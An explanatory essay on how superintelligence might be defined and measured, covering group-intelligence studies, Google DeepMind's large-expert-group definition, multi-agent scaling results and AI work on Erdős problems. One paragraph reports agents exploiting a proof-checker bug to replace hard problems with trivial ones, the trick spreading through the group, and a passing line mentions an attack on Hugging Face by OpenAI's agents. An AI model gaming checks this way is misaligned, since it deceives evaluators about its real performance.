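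Thorndike's crosswords fit Bostrom's account of what groups find hard. People solving a crossword can each contribute the words they know, and the crossing letters help check the answers. When they make a crossword, every word restricts the others, so the work is harder to divide.

Gordon's result depends on errors cancelling out. If each person's guess has a random error of typical size σ, and everyone also shares a bias b, the typical error of the average of n guesses is

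√(b² + σ²/n)

Suppose each person's random error is 20 grams and the shared bias is 5 grams. One person is typically wrong by about 20.6 grams, and the average of a hundred people by about 5.4. The average of ten thousand people is still wrong by about 5.0, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share. The crowd's near-disaster against Carlsen also came from a shared bias.

Shaw found that groups have another advantage, which is that members catch each other's mistakes. On problems that no group solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the person who made the suggestion had rejected it. But part of any group's advantage is having more attempts, as with the pooled human scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. Adding people also doesn't always help, since Taylor and Faust found that groups of four gained nothing over pairs.

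AI Impacts concludes that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence. That doesn't show that they beat the best individual.

The best-known modern paper, *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), compares groups with each other. It tested whether groups that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, as individuals do. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgments, then played draughts against a computer. A single factor, called c, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the groups' scores. It also predicted how well they played draughts (a correlation of 0.52). A second study with 152 groups of two to five people produced similar results.

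The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Across both studies, c correlated only 0.15 with the average member's intelligence and 0.19 with the most intelligent member's. It correlated more strongly (0.26) with how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. Woolley and colleagues also had 63 people do the second study's final task alone, but they used those results to check whether intelligence predicted individual performance, not whether groups did better than individuals.

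Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this finding in 2017, reporting that in three studies, members' intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies and again found a general factor that depended more on how groups worked together than on their members' skills. Testing a team's members would predict the team's ability fairly well if Bates and Gupta are right, but if Woolley is right, the team itself has to be tested.

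Neither side tested anything like a corporation. Woolley's groups had at most five members and worked together for a few hours, while a company may have thousands who have worked together for years. *Superintelligence 5* looked for evidence of how much more intelligent human systems become as they grow and didn't find much. In the discussion below it, one reader used lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. Either explanation could account for the decline, so the estimate can't show how much of it comes from the growth of the scientific community.

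### What an organisation can serve as a reference for

The comparison with organisations is most useful for tasks that no individual can do. One person can't design a modern airliner or provide all the treatments that a hospital offers, so an individual baseline would be close to zero. An AI system could beat that baseline and still be of no use to an aircraft manufacturer. Groups were responsible for most of the largest human achievements, from cathedrals to the Moon landings, so judging whether AI could do something similar requires comparing it with those groups. A reader of AI Impacts' article suggested that an AI would probably have to match a large scientific institute, not one person, before it could improve itself. Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence also refers to large groups of experts.

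But "as capable as a corporation" needs at least as much detail as "human level". The task matters most, since the same company could be far better than any person at designing aircraft and worse than one good player at Go. The rules also matter, since Karpov easily beat a crowd at chess in 1996, while Kasparov needed four months to beat one that had coaches, a forum and Krush's tree of moves. A company's results also depend on its factories, patents, customers and credit, which an AI system wouldn't acquire just by being equally intelligent. And companies now use AI, so anyone making the comparison has to specify which tools the employees had.

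Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence doesn't require wisdom. He imagines an organisation that could invent most kinds of technology and run most kinds of business, but that got a few crucial questions wrong and collapsed. It would still meet his definition if it were capable enough.

A single department is easier to use as a reference than a whole corporation. An insurer's claims office, for example, may have records of how many claims it settled last year, what that cost, how long customers waited and how many decisions it had to reverse. The insurer could give an AI system the same claims, files and budget and compare the results. It would also have to decide whether to count work that other departments do for the claims office, such as investigating suspected fraud.

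## Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence by large groups of experts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It describes AGI as a system about as intelligent as one person, which in practice means performing like the median person on most cognitive tasks. DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* calls this "Competent AGI".

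To show how large, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. With 20,000 experts, the work comes to

20,000 × 10 = 200,000 person-years

Google DeepMind defines superintelligence by comparison with large groups of experts, such as an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to outperform such a group reliably, whatever the problem.

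A system that matched the leading specialist in every field would be far above the threshold for AGI but still below the one for ASI. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level in every field would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too, but they don't define any levels between AGI and ASI because their paper doesn't need them. Using the definition to track progress would require such levels, since AI might take years to get from one threshold to the other.

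### What the conditions do

A system must outperform a large group of experts at virtually all tasks. This excludes systems that are superhuman in only one field, such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The size of the group makes the standard well above what a talented individual could do.

The definition by Genewein and colleagues refers to the best result that a large group recruited from all of humanity could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. This accounts for Yudkowsky's point that a huge company would play Go no better than its strongest player, because the group could let that player choose the moves and use thousands of people only for projects such as an airliner. Real organisations lose time to meetings and sometimes overrule the one employee who is right, so an AI system could outperform every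 existing company and still fall short of this ideal group.

The fixed date stops the human side from improving without limit as people get better tools. At the extreme, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that experts starting from the technology of 2010 could not build an ASI in ten years.

In ten years, however, the experts could build a lot of other AI. Chess programs had passed the best human player by about 2006, so the experts would have them from the first day. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player in 2017, only seven years after the experts' starting date, and far fewer than 20,000 people built it. A group with a decade to prepare for a Go match could presumably write a similar program. An ASI might therefore have to beat the group's software at Go, which is much harder than beating its best human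 player. This makes the reference group less purely human than it sounds, but the definition doesn't exclude such software, and it is hard to think of a fair rule that would, since writing software is one of the main ways experts solve problems.

### Why a group and not a person

One reason for choosing a group is that an AI system may resemble one. Genewein and colleagues point out that a single ASI could consist of millions of copies of a model working at once, just as chatbots already run as many copies. If one copy does the work of one accountant and a million copies do the work of a million, the result of comparing the system with one accountant depends on how many copies count as the system. Using a large group as the reference point lets them avoid deciding where an individual AI ends and a collective begins.

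Another reason is that AI has advantages over people that grow with computing power. Today's models can take in several books in seconds. With more or faster computers, an AI system can think faster, keep more in its working memory and run more copies of itself. Each copy has everything the original has learned, and the copies can share new experiences directly. People also benefit from faster computers, but they can't use them to make copies of themselves.

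Computer chip research shows how much this could matter. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more people takes years, but if an AI could do the same research, its owner could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, the copies would still have to wait for experiments. Adding researchers doesn't make a chemical reaction finish sooner, for example.

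These are good reasons to compare AI with groups, but they don't explain why the group should have tens of thousands of members or work for ten years. A group ten times smaller would serve the same purpose. The authors say they want an intuitive description and a clear step above AGI, without a precise threshold, and the figures are good enough for that.

Another possible threshold is the point at which adding people no longer improves an AI's results. This is attractive because researchers could test it with real people, and the result is important to know. But it would make a poor definition of superintelligence, because it depends on the partnership as much as on the AI. In chess, the date when human partners stopped helping depends on how long the players have to think and how well the team is organised. People can also fail to improve the results of an only moderately good system because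 it is hard to work with. And they may still improve the results of a vastly superior system if they have information it lacks, such as what they want.

### A measure that doesn't mention people

Two of the paper's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had already proposed a measure of intelligence that needs no human reference at all. Their score, published in 2007, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

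Here π is the agent, either a person or a machine, and μ is an environment, meaning a world with a task in it. V is the total reward the agent can expect to get there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, which measures the environment's complexity. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, and simpler ones count for more.

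Suppose the shortest programs for two environments are 10 and 20 bits long. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so the simpler environment counts 1,024 times as much. Going from complete failure to a perfect result in the complex environment would raise the score about as much as improving by a tenth of a percentage point in the simple one.

Nobody can calculate an agent's score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general method for finding K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those may still be running, and no method can always tell whether a program will ever finish. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length. A translation between languages that adds 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, although mathematicians often treat the choice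 of language as minor because the number of added bits is fixed.

The measure is still useful for thinking about what lies above human level. It puts all agents on one continuous scale where humans have no special place, so it gives no reason to expect progress to stop near human level. The highest possible score belongs by definition to Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which considers every possible explanation of what it has observed and plans accordingly. AIXI can't be built either, but programs can approximate it and get better with more computing power. For the simplest approximations, steady gains require extremely fast growth in computing power, so the theory is little help in predicting how quickly real systems will improve.

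Genewein and colleagues use the score only as a guide and acknowledge its weaknesses. Two agents with the same score could be good at different things. An average over every possible world may also be a poor measure of usefulness in this one, since tasks that people care about, such as running a hospital, are very complex and would have almost no weight. They suggest the tasks could be restricted to those of current or future human interest. That would make the score more relevant, but the measure would again depend on people, because somebody would have to decide what people are interested in.

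They also ask whether AI's uneven abilities reflect a basic property of intelligent systems or result from comparing AI with people. The answer affects how seriously to take Grace's objection to "human level", which rests on this unevenness. If the unevenness comes only from the comparison, people would look just as uneven when measured against a machine.

### Whether more agents do better

The definition makes group performance matter for forecasting as well as measurement. Genewein and colleagues suggest that even if individual models stopped improving at the level of the median person, enough of them working together might amount to an ASI. They cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, one worker would become more than 15,000 in three years. Those 15,000 copies might not achieve what 15,000 experts can, and researchers have begun to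 test this on a small scale.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single AI agent with four ways of organising several. The agents worked separately, worked under a coordinator, talked to each other as equals, or combined the last two. The researchers tried 260 combinations of model, organisation and task, and kept the tools, instructions and computing power the same. Coordination helped less once a single agent was fairly good at a task. The extra work of coordinating tended to hurt performance on tasks that required many tools. Groups without a central check were more likely to pass errors on.

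Larger groups can even do worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose as agents were added, then fell. The effect depended heavily on the task. On abstract algebra and formal logic, the accuracy of agents based on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was about 27 percent lower with eight agents than with one, because redundant and conflicting arguments disrupted the chain of reasoning. On factual questions, larger groups sometimes recovered part of what smaller groups had lost. The amount of text the agents had to process grew with the square of their number, as one would expect if every agent reads what every other agent writes. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 20,000 form about 200 million.

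The results of earlier studies vary widely, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025).

| Group size | Result in one or more studies |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 agents | Best size in some studies |
| 3 to 9 | Clear gains up to 5 agents, then very small ones |
| 5 to 10 | A significant drop in accuracy |
| Up to 40 | Steady but modest gains from voting without debate |
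| More than 1,000 | Gains proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents |

The last result is the most relevant to a group of 20,000. With logarithmic growth, each doubling of the group adds the same amount, so going from a thousand agents to a million would help only as much as going from one to a thousand did.

Much of the problem is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly this limits a group. If n agents each estimate a quantity and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

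n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth almost 5. No number of agents is worth more than 5. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after the finding that people pull less hard on a rope when more of them are pulling, proposes a way to estimate this kind of limit from a small trial. One number in its formula, β, shows whether larger groups keep adding independent evidence. If β is about zero, the group has hit a ceiling, and if it is positive, more agents still help.

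Mixing different kinds of agents is one way to raise the limit. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that returns diminish in both uniform and mixed groups, but later in the mixed ones. This fits Genewein and colleagues' view that human groups succeed by dividing work and combining different specialists. They note that today's AI groups gain mostly from dividing work, because their specialists are often the same model with different instructions.

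Large groups of AI agents may still work, because most of these experiments used voting or debate on questions with short answers, where there is little work to divide, even among human experts. A fair test of the definition would give much stronger models than Llama-3.1-70B a task like designing an airliner. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that large numbers of agents can organise themselves for some purposes. But the experimental results do count against treating a group's size as a measure of its ability. Genewein and colleagues themselves call for "multi-agent scaling laws" that would show how performance depends on the number of agents, their organisation and the task.

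### Testing for an ASI

No one can run the trial the definition describes. Paying 20,000 experts $150,000 a year for ten years would cost $30 billion, and that would cover only one task out of "virtually all". The experts would also have to forget everything they had learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues concede that tests built directly on their definition would be completely impractical. They add that we might not recognise an ASI if we were given one, and certainly would not if we gave it only mundane tasks.

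The definition can still rule systems out. Groups of experts solved many problems between 2010 and 2020, and their results are on record. An AI system that repeatedly failed at such problems would not be an ASI. Success would be harder to interpret, because the system would probably have had access to the published solution.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that tries to avoid this. Like the 2010 rule, it cuts off later knowledge. An AI system would get only the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s, and would have to come up with general relativity. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI clearly couldn't do it. But far less text existed then, and a model trained on so little might fail for that reason alone. Passing would be remarkable, but it would show that the system could match one physicist and the people who helped him, a much lower bar than matching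 20,000 experts.

Genewein and colleagues want researchers to develop tests that keep working above the level of human experts and need little human involvement. They list several candidates.

| Kind of test | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | AI systems play against each other, as chess engines do | Ranks the systems, but only at the chosen game |
| Automatic test-setting | One AI writes the problems that best separate other AIs | The problems may not matter to anybody |
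| Compression | AI finds the shortest description of data whose complexity is known | Far removed from practical work |
| Indirect measures | Researchers record gains in productivity or savings of resources | Many other things affect these figures |
| Open-ended goals | AI tries to advance science | Results are rare and slow to arrive |

Google DeepMind's researchers raise the difficulty with open-ended goals themselves, and the other difficulties follow from how the tests work. Competition has the best record, since it has distinguished stronger chess engines from weaker ones for decades after people stopped being useful opponents. But KataGo's losses to amateurs suggest that even a program with a long series of wins can have a serious undetected weakness.

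Genewein and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about perplexity, which OpenAI favours as a measure of how smart a model is. They write that measuring prediction errors on human-written text, as perplexity does, won't usefully distinguish superhuman systems. OpenAI could reply that predicting a text may take more intelligence than writing it. For example, to predict the results section of a chemistry paper, a model would have to know how the experiment turned out, but the chemists only had to observe the result. The compression tests in the table are a compromise of sorts, because they also reward good prediction but don't depend on human-written text.

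Another risk of testing groups of agents is that one agent's way of cheating can spread to the others. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A tester who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have concluded that the group was improving.

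### Other comparisons with groups

Most descriptions of superintelligence are vaguer than DeepMind's about which people are being compared with the AI. Bostrom's general definition, quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), is an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of "humans" in virtually all domains of interest. It doesn't specify individuals or groups, though his separate category of collective superintelligence uses existing groups as a reference. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is closer to DeepMind's definition because it describes a superintelligence doing things that no person "or even collection of humans" can, but it doesn't specify the size of the collection.

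Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, popularised the comparison of AI to a whole population in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which described a future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and run as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. In early 2025 he wrote that AI could resemble a new country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030.

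A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work a year. They would finish the 200,000 person-years of work done by the experts in DeepMind's definition in about a week, if the work divided perfectly and never had to wait for an experiment. Since no real project is like that, a system could fit one description but not the other. Amodei describes how clever, numerous and fast the copies are, while Genewein and colleagues describe what the system has to achieve. If the copies all made the same mistakes, a datacentre could fit Amodei's description and still perform worse than a well-organised research field.

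OpenAI has used organisations as a reference too. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its employees a scale of progress with five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. At the top level, AI can do the work of an organisation. This is a much lower standard than DeepMind's if any organisation counts, even a village bakery. It also requires AI only to do the work, not to do it better than people. The level is too vague to be a good basis for announcements, but an insurer could apply it to its own claims office and find out within a year whether AI could do the office's work.

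## Testing AI on problems that no one has solved

Nobody can run the trial in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, but unsolved mathematics problems allow a similar comparison because people have already tried to solve them. An AI system that solves a problem specialists have worked on for decades without success has done something their whole field had not managed. Unlike the ordinary tiers of FrontierMath, such problems need no answer key, because a proof can show that an answer is right even if nobody knew it beforehand.

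AI companies announced many solutions of this kind in 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Solving ten problems is stronger evidence of ability if the AI tried twelve than if it tried ten thousand. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance.

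### 68 statements and 300 dollars

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were open in August 2026. He chose 65 that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and required that a solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. Epoch AI tested AI on these problems, written as 68 separate statements to prove or disprove.

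Each model gets one attempt at each statement, and the attempt ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours, whichever comes first. The model works without human help or internet access, but it has a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Epoch AI first tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved a third problem, at a cost of $405. It was able to spend nearly twice the intended amount because OpenAI had not yet published its prices and Epoch AI used provisional ones. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count that solution, but a $500 limit would have allowed it and raised the score to three.

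Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. The table covers all attempts, including the first ones.

| Problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose groups all have different sums can be denser than Erdős believed | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are close enough to two-colourable need at most three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
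| 126 | The sums of pairs from a set of numbers must have many different prime factors | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 occurs as a growth rate in a certain problem about networks | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other models solved none. Its lead on those two problems was almost certainly not luck, though the count of two to none would by itself be weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models.

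Counting every attempt raises the number of problems solved from two to five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. That is about $10,000 per problem solved in the benchmark run and at least $44,000 overall, though some of the extra money went on solving the same problems again. Epoch AI also made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the remaining statements, or about three each. If Astra had a one in three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time, so it may have been able to solve a few more.

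The first scores soon became outdated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and the page attributes many of them to a large release by OpenAI that month.

### A problem from 1931

Erdős called problem 1 "perhaps my first serious problem" and posed it in 1931, when he was 18. He wanted to know how small N can be if n different whole numbers are chosen from 1 to N and no two groups of them have the same sum. For n = 4, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which lower the largest number from 8 to 7.

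The powers of two give N = 0.5 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that no method could do better than this by more than a constant factor, meaning that N is always at least c × 2ⁿ for some fixed c above zero.

A simple count gives a weaker lower limit on N. The n numbers form 2ⁿ groups, including the empty one, and all the groups have different sums between 0 and nN. So nN must be at least 2ⁿ − 1, and N can't be much below 2ⁿ/n. In the 1950s, Erdős and Leo Moser raised this limit to a constant multiple of 2ⁿ/√n. In 1998, Tom Bohman found sets with N as small as about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. It remained unclear whether better methods could keep lowering 0.22 towards zero.

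Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any fraction ε, however small, there are sets with N no greater than ε × 2ⁿ. The proof constructs ever larger square tables of fractions, called matrices, whose determinants shrink towards zero, and turns them into sets of numbers. It doesn't show how large n has to be for a given ε, though Bloom thinks a little more work could probably establish this. To understand the argument, he reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. The limit found by Erdős and Moser still stands, so the best possible N remains unknown.

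Epoch AI's checking program compared the statement Astra had proved with a trusted copy of the question and confirmed that the proof used no extra assumptions. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each logical step, then checked the whole proof. These checks established that the conjecture was false before anyone understood why.

### Why "unsolved" is a rough measure of difficulty

A problem can be listed as open because it is hard, because few people have tried it, or because the person keeping the list has missed the solution. In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.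 GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

GPT-5 had still done something useful, since searching through scattered papers with inconsistent terms can take a mathematician a long time. But it hadn't added to what the field already knew.

A problem may be unsolved only because few people have tried it, which is harder to detect than a solution in an overlooked paper. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Bloom meant his selection to exclude such problems, and he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this quality. He acknowledges that the selection is his own judgment. Seven of the problems concern the same type of set, a favourite topic of his.

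Even a famous problem may turn out to have an easy solution. Problem 548, which dates from 1962, was known as one of the most tantalising in its area, and mathematicians had proved many special cases. Astra's proof of the full conjecture was "surprisingly short and elegant". Bloom considers Astra's proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expects mathematicians to need some time to understand how it relates to earlier work.

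How much credit an AI deserves for solving an open problem depends partly on how close earlier work had come to the answer. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and its first press release said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. People combine existing ideas too, so this doesn't make the proofs worthless, but it means the field had come closer to the answers than OpenAI suggested.

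When a problem has a numerical record, evaluators can compare an AI's result with that record instead of only marking the problem solved or unsolved. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. A test that counted only new records would have scored the 36 ties and the eight shortfalls the same.

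### How fast mathematicians solve such problems

People start with a score of zero on FrontierMath Erdős because Bloom left out every problem they had already solved. On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, the choice of puzzles gave the human panel a score of 100 percent. Astra's two solutions therefore show that it can add something to what the field has done, not that it is a better mathematician than the field as a whole.

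The proper control is the rate at which mathematicians solve comparable problems over the same length of time. If they normally solved two of Bloom's 68 problems a year, we would expect half a problem in three months, and 17 would be extraordinary. If they normally solved 20 a year, we would expect five in three months, and 17 would be impressive but much less strange. These rates are hypothetical, and neither Adamczewski and Bloom nor Epoch AI's results page gives a real one.

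Researchers could estimate how often people solve such problems without AI by looking at an earlier decade, before AI could help. The main difficulty is that anyone who now picks "comparable" problems from, say, 2010 will know which ones people solved by 2020. Erdős's cash prizes could partly address this, because he set them according to how hard or important he thought each problem was. Researchers could count how many prize problems of each value were open in 2010 and how many were still open ten years later. But the prizes are an imperfect guide, and Bloom left out some problems with large prizes.

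A control group working today would be less useful, because AI has changed how mathematicians work. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's September warning that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can trigger a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. Tao feared that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas. If they did, human progress would slow, and AI would look better by comparison even if it hadn't improved.

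### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. OpenAI had given it roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

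If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the true rate may be higher. The rate can't be compared with Astra's 3 percent on Bloom's statements, since many of the 4,000 problems may have been easier. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). With that list, other mathematicians could judge how hard the whole collection was.

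Infobae also reports that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs. People have to check the rest for mistakes, and they quickly found some. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Together these are about 2 percent of the manuscripts, but that figure includes only the problems found early on. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, with some possibly serious errors.

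Some papers are hard to check because they are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". A Financial Times report, relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), said that in late November the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, still hadn't been verified. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

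Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show how much help the model had in finding it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the work.

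### What a proof checker leaves to people

Formal checking greatly reduces the work of judging proofs. In the second round of First Proof, a test that uses unpublished problems, thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. The organisers would need referees again for every new AI system. In FrontierMath Erdős, people approve each formal statement once, and a computer can then judge any number of attempts.

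This makes the test harder for the AI, which must translate its argument into Lean as well as find it. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of an advanced result that the paper could cite. An AI could therefore solve a problem on Bloom's list and still fail the test because it ran out of money while formalising the proof.

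Somebody also has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. Erdős problem 741, which isn't in Bloom's selection, concerns the "density" of certain sets. Mathematicians define density in several ways, and Lean can't determine which one Erdős meant. An AI system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

A much bigger dispute of this kind followed OpenAI's claim in October to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Proving this is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile post on a Columbia University mathematics website, argues that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the problem, this form does not count unless the solver also proves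 further properties. If the post is right, the proof could pass every check in Lean and still bring no one closer to the prize.

The formal proof may also differ from the one that people read. In September, OpenAI released a written solution and a Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two didn't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check doesn't show that the written argument is sound.

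Whether a result matters is a different kind of judgment, which Bloom makes for the benchmark before any model starts work. The benchmark also gives no credit for some things that mathematicians value, such as showing that a conjecture would imply a more famous open one. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right statements is often much harder than proving them.

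A result can be useful before people understand it. Kim said that the Hodge proof, if correct, had spared him some technical difficulties in his own research. But people are often interested in the explanation as well as the answer. The number theorist Ana Caraiani told the Financial Times that mathematics had never been only about proving things.

AI systems may already be choosing some of the questions they answer. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that parts of OpenAI's October release answered questions so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine about this. If the model did pose them, mathematicians will have to judge whether the questions were worth asking as well as whether the answers are correct.

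## Comparing AI with human civilisation

An AI system that proves a theorem no mathematician could prove still depends on people to make its chips and supply its electricity. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed measuring this dependence by asking what would happen to the output of a whole sector of the economy if people stopped working in it. So far, output would always have fallen to zero. As she writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, farmers have far more machinery than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody did any farm work, the machines would stand idle and people would starve, as they would have then.

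### Three milestones for a sector

Cotra names three thresholds for comparing AI with people in a sector. The sector reaches adequacy when AI can first produce any output without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output.

Suppose a country grows tomatoes in glasshouses, where AI manages the crop and controls the robots. The table gives the country's output in thousands of tonnes a year. People working without AI still have the pumps, heating and other equipment they had before AI.

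| Stage | People and AI | AI alone | People alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 40% |
| Adequacy | 120 | 6 | 60 | 95% | 50% |
| Parity | 200 | 70 | 60 | 65% | 70% |
| Supremacy | 300 | 330 | 60 | 10% gain | 80% |

In the first three rows, the two losses add up to well over 100 percent. If T is the output of people and AI together, A the output of AI alone and P the output of people alone, the sum of the losses is

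(T − A)/T + (T − P)/T = 2 − (A + P)/T

The sum equals 100 percent only if A + P = T, as it would if people and AI worked in separate glasshouses and never helped each other. It is higher when each makes the other more productive. Before adequacy, for example, the AI can grow nothing by itself but helps people grow 40,000 more tonnes. At supremacy the sum falls to 70 percent because people now hinder the AI.

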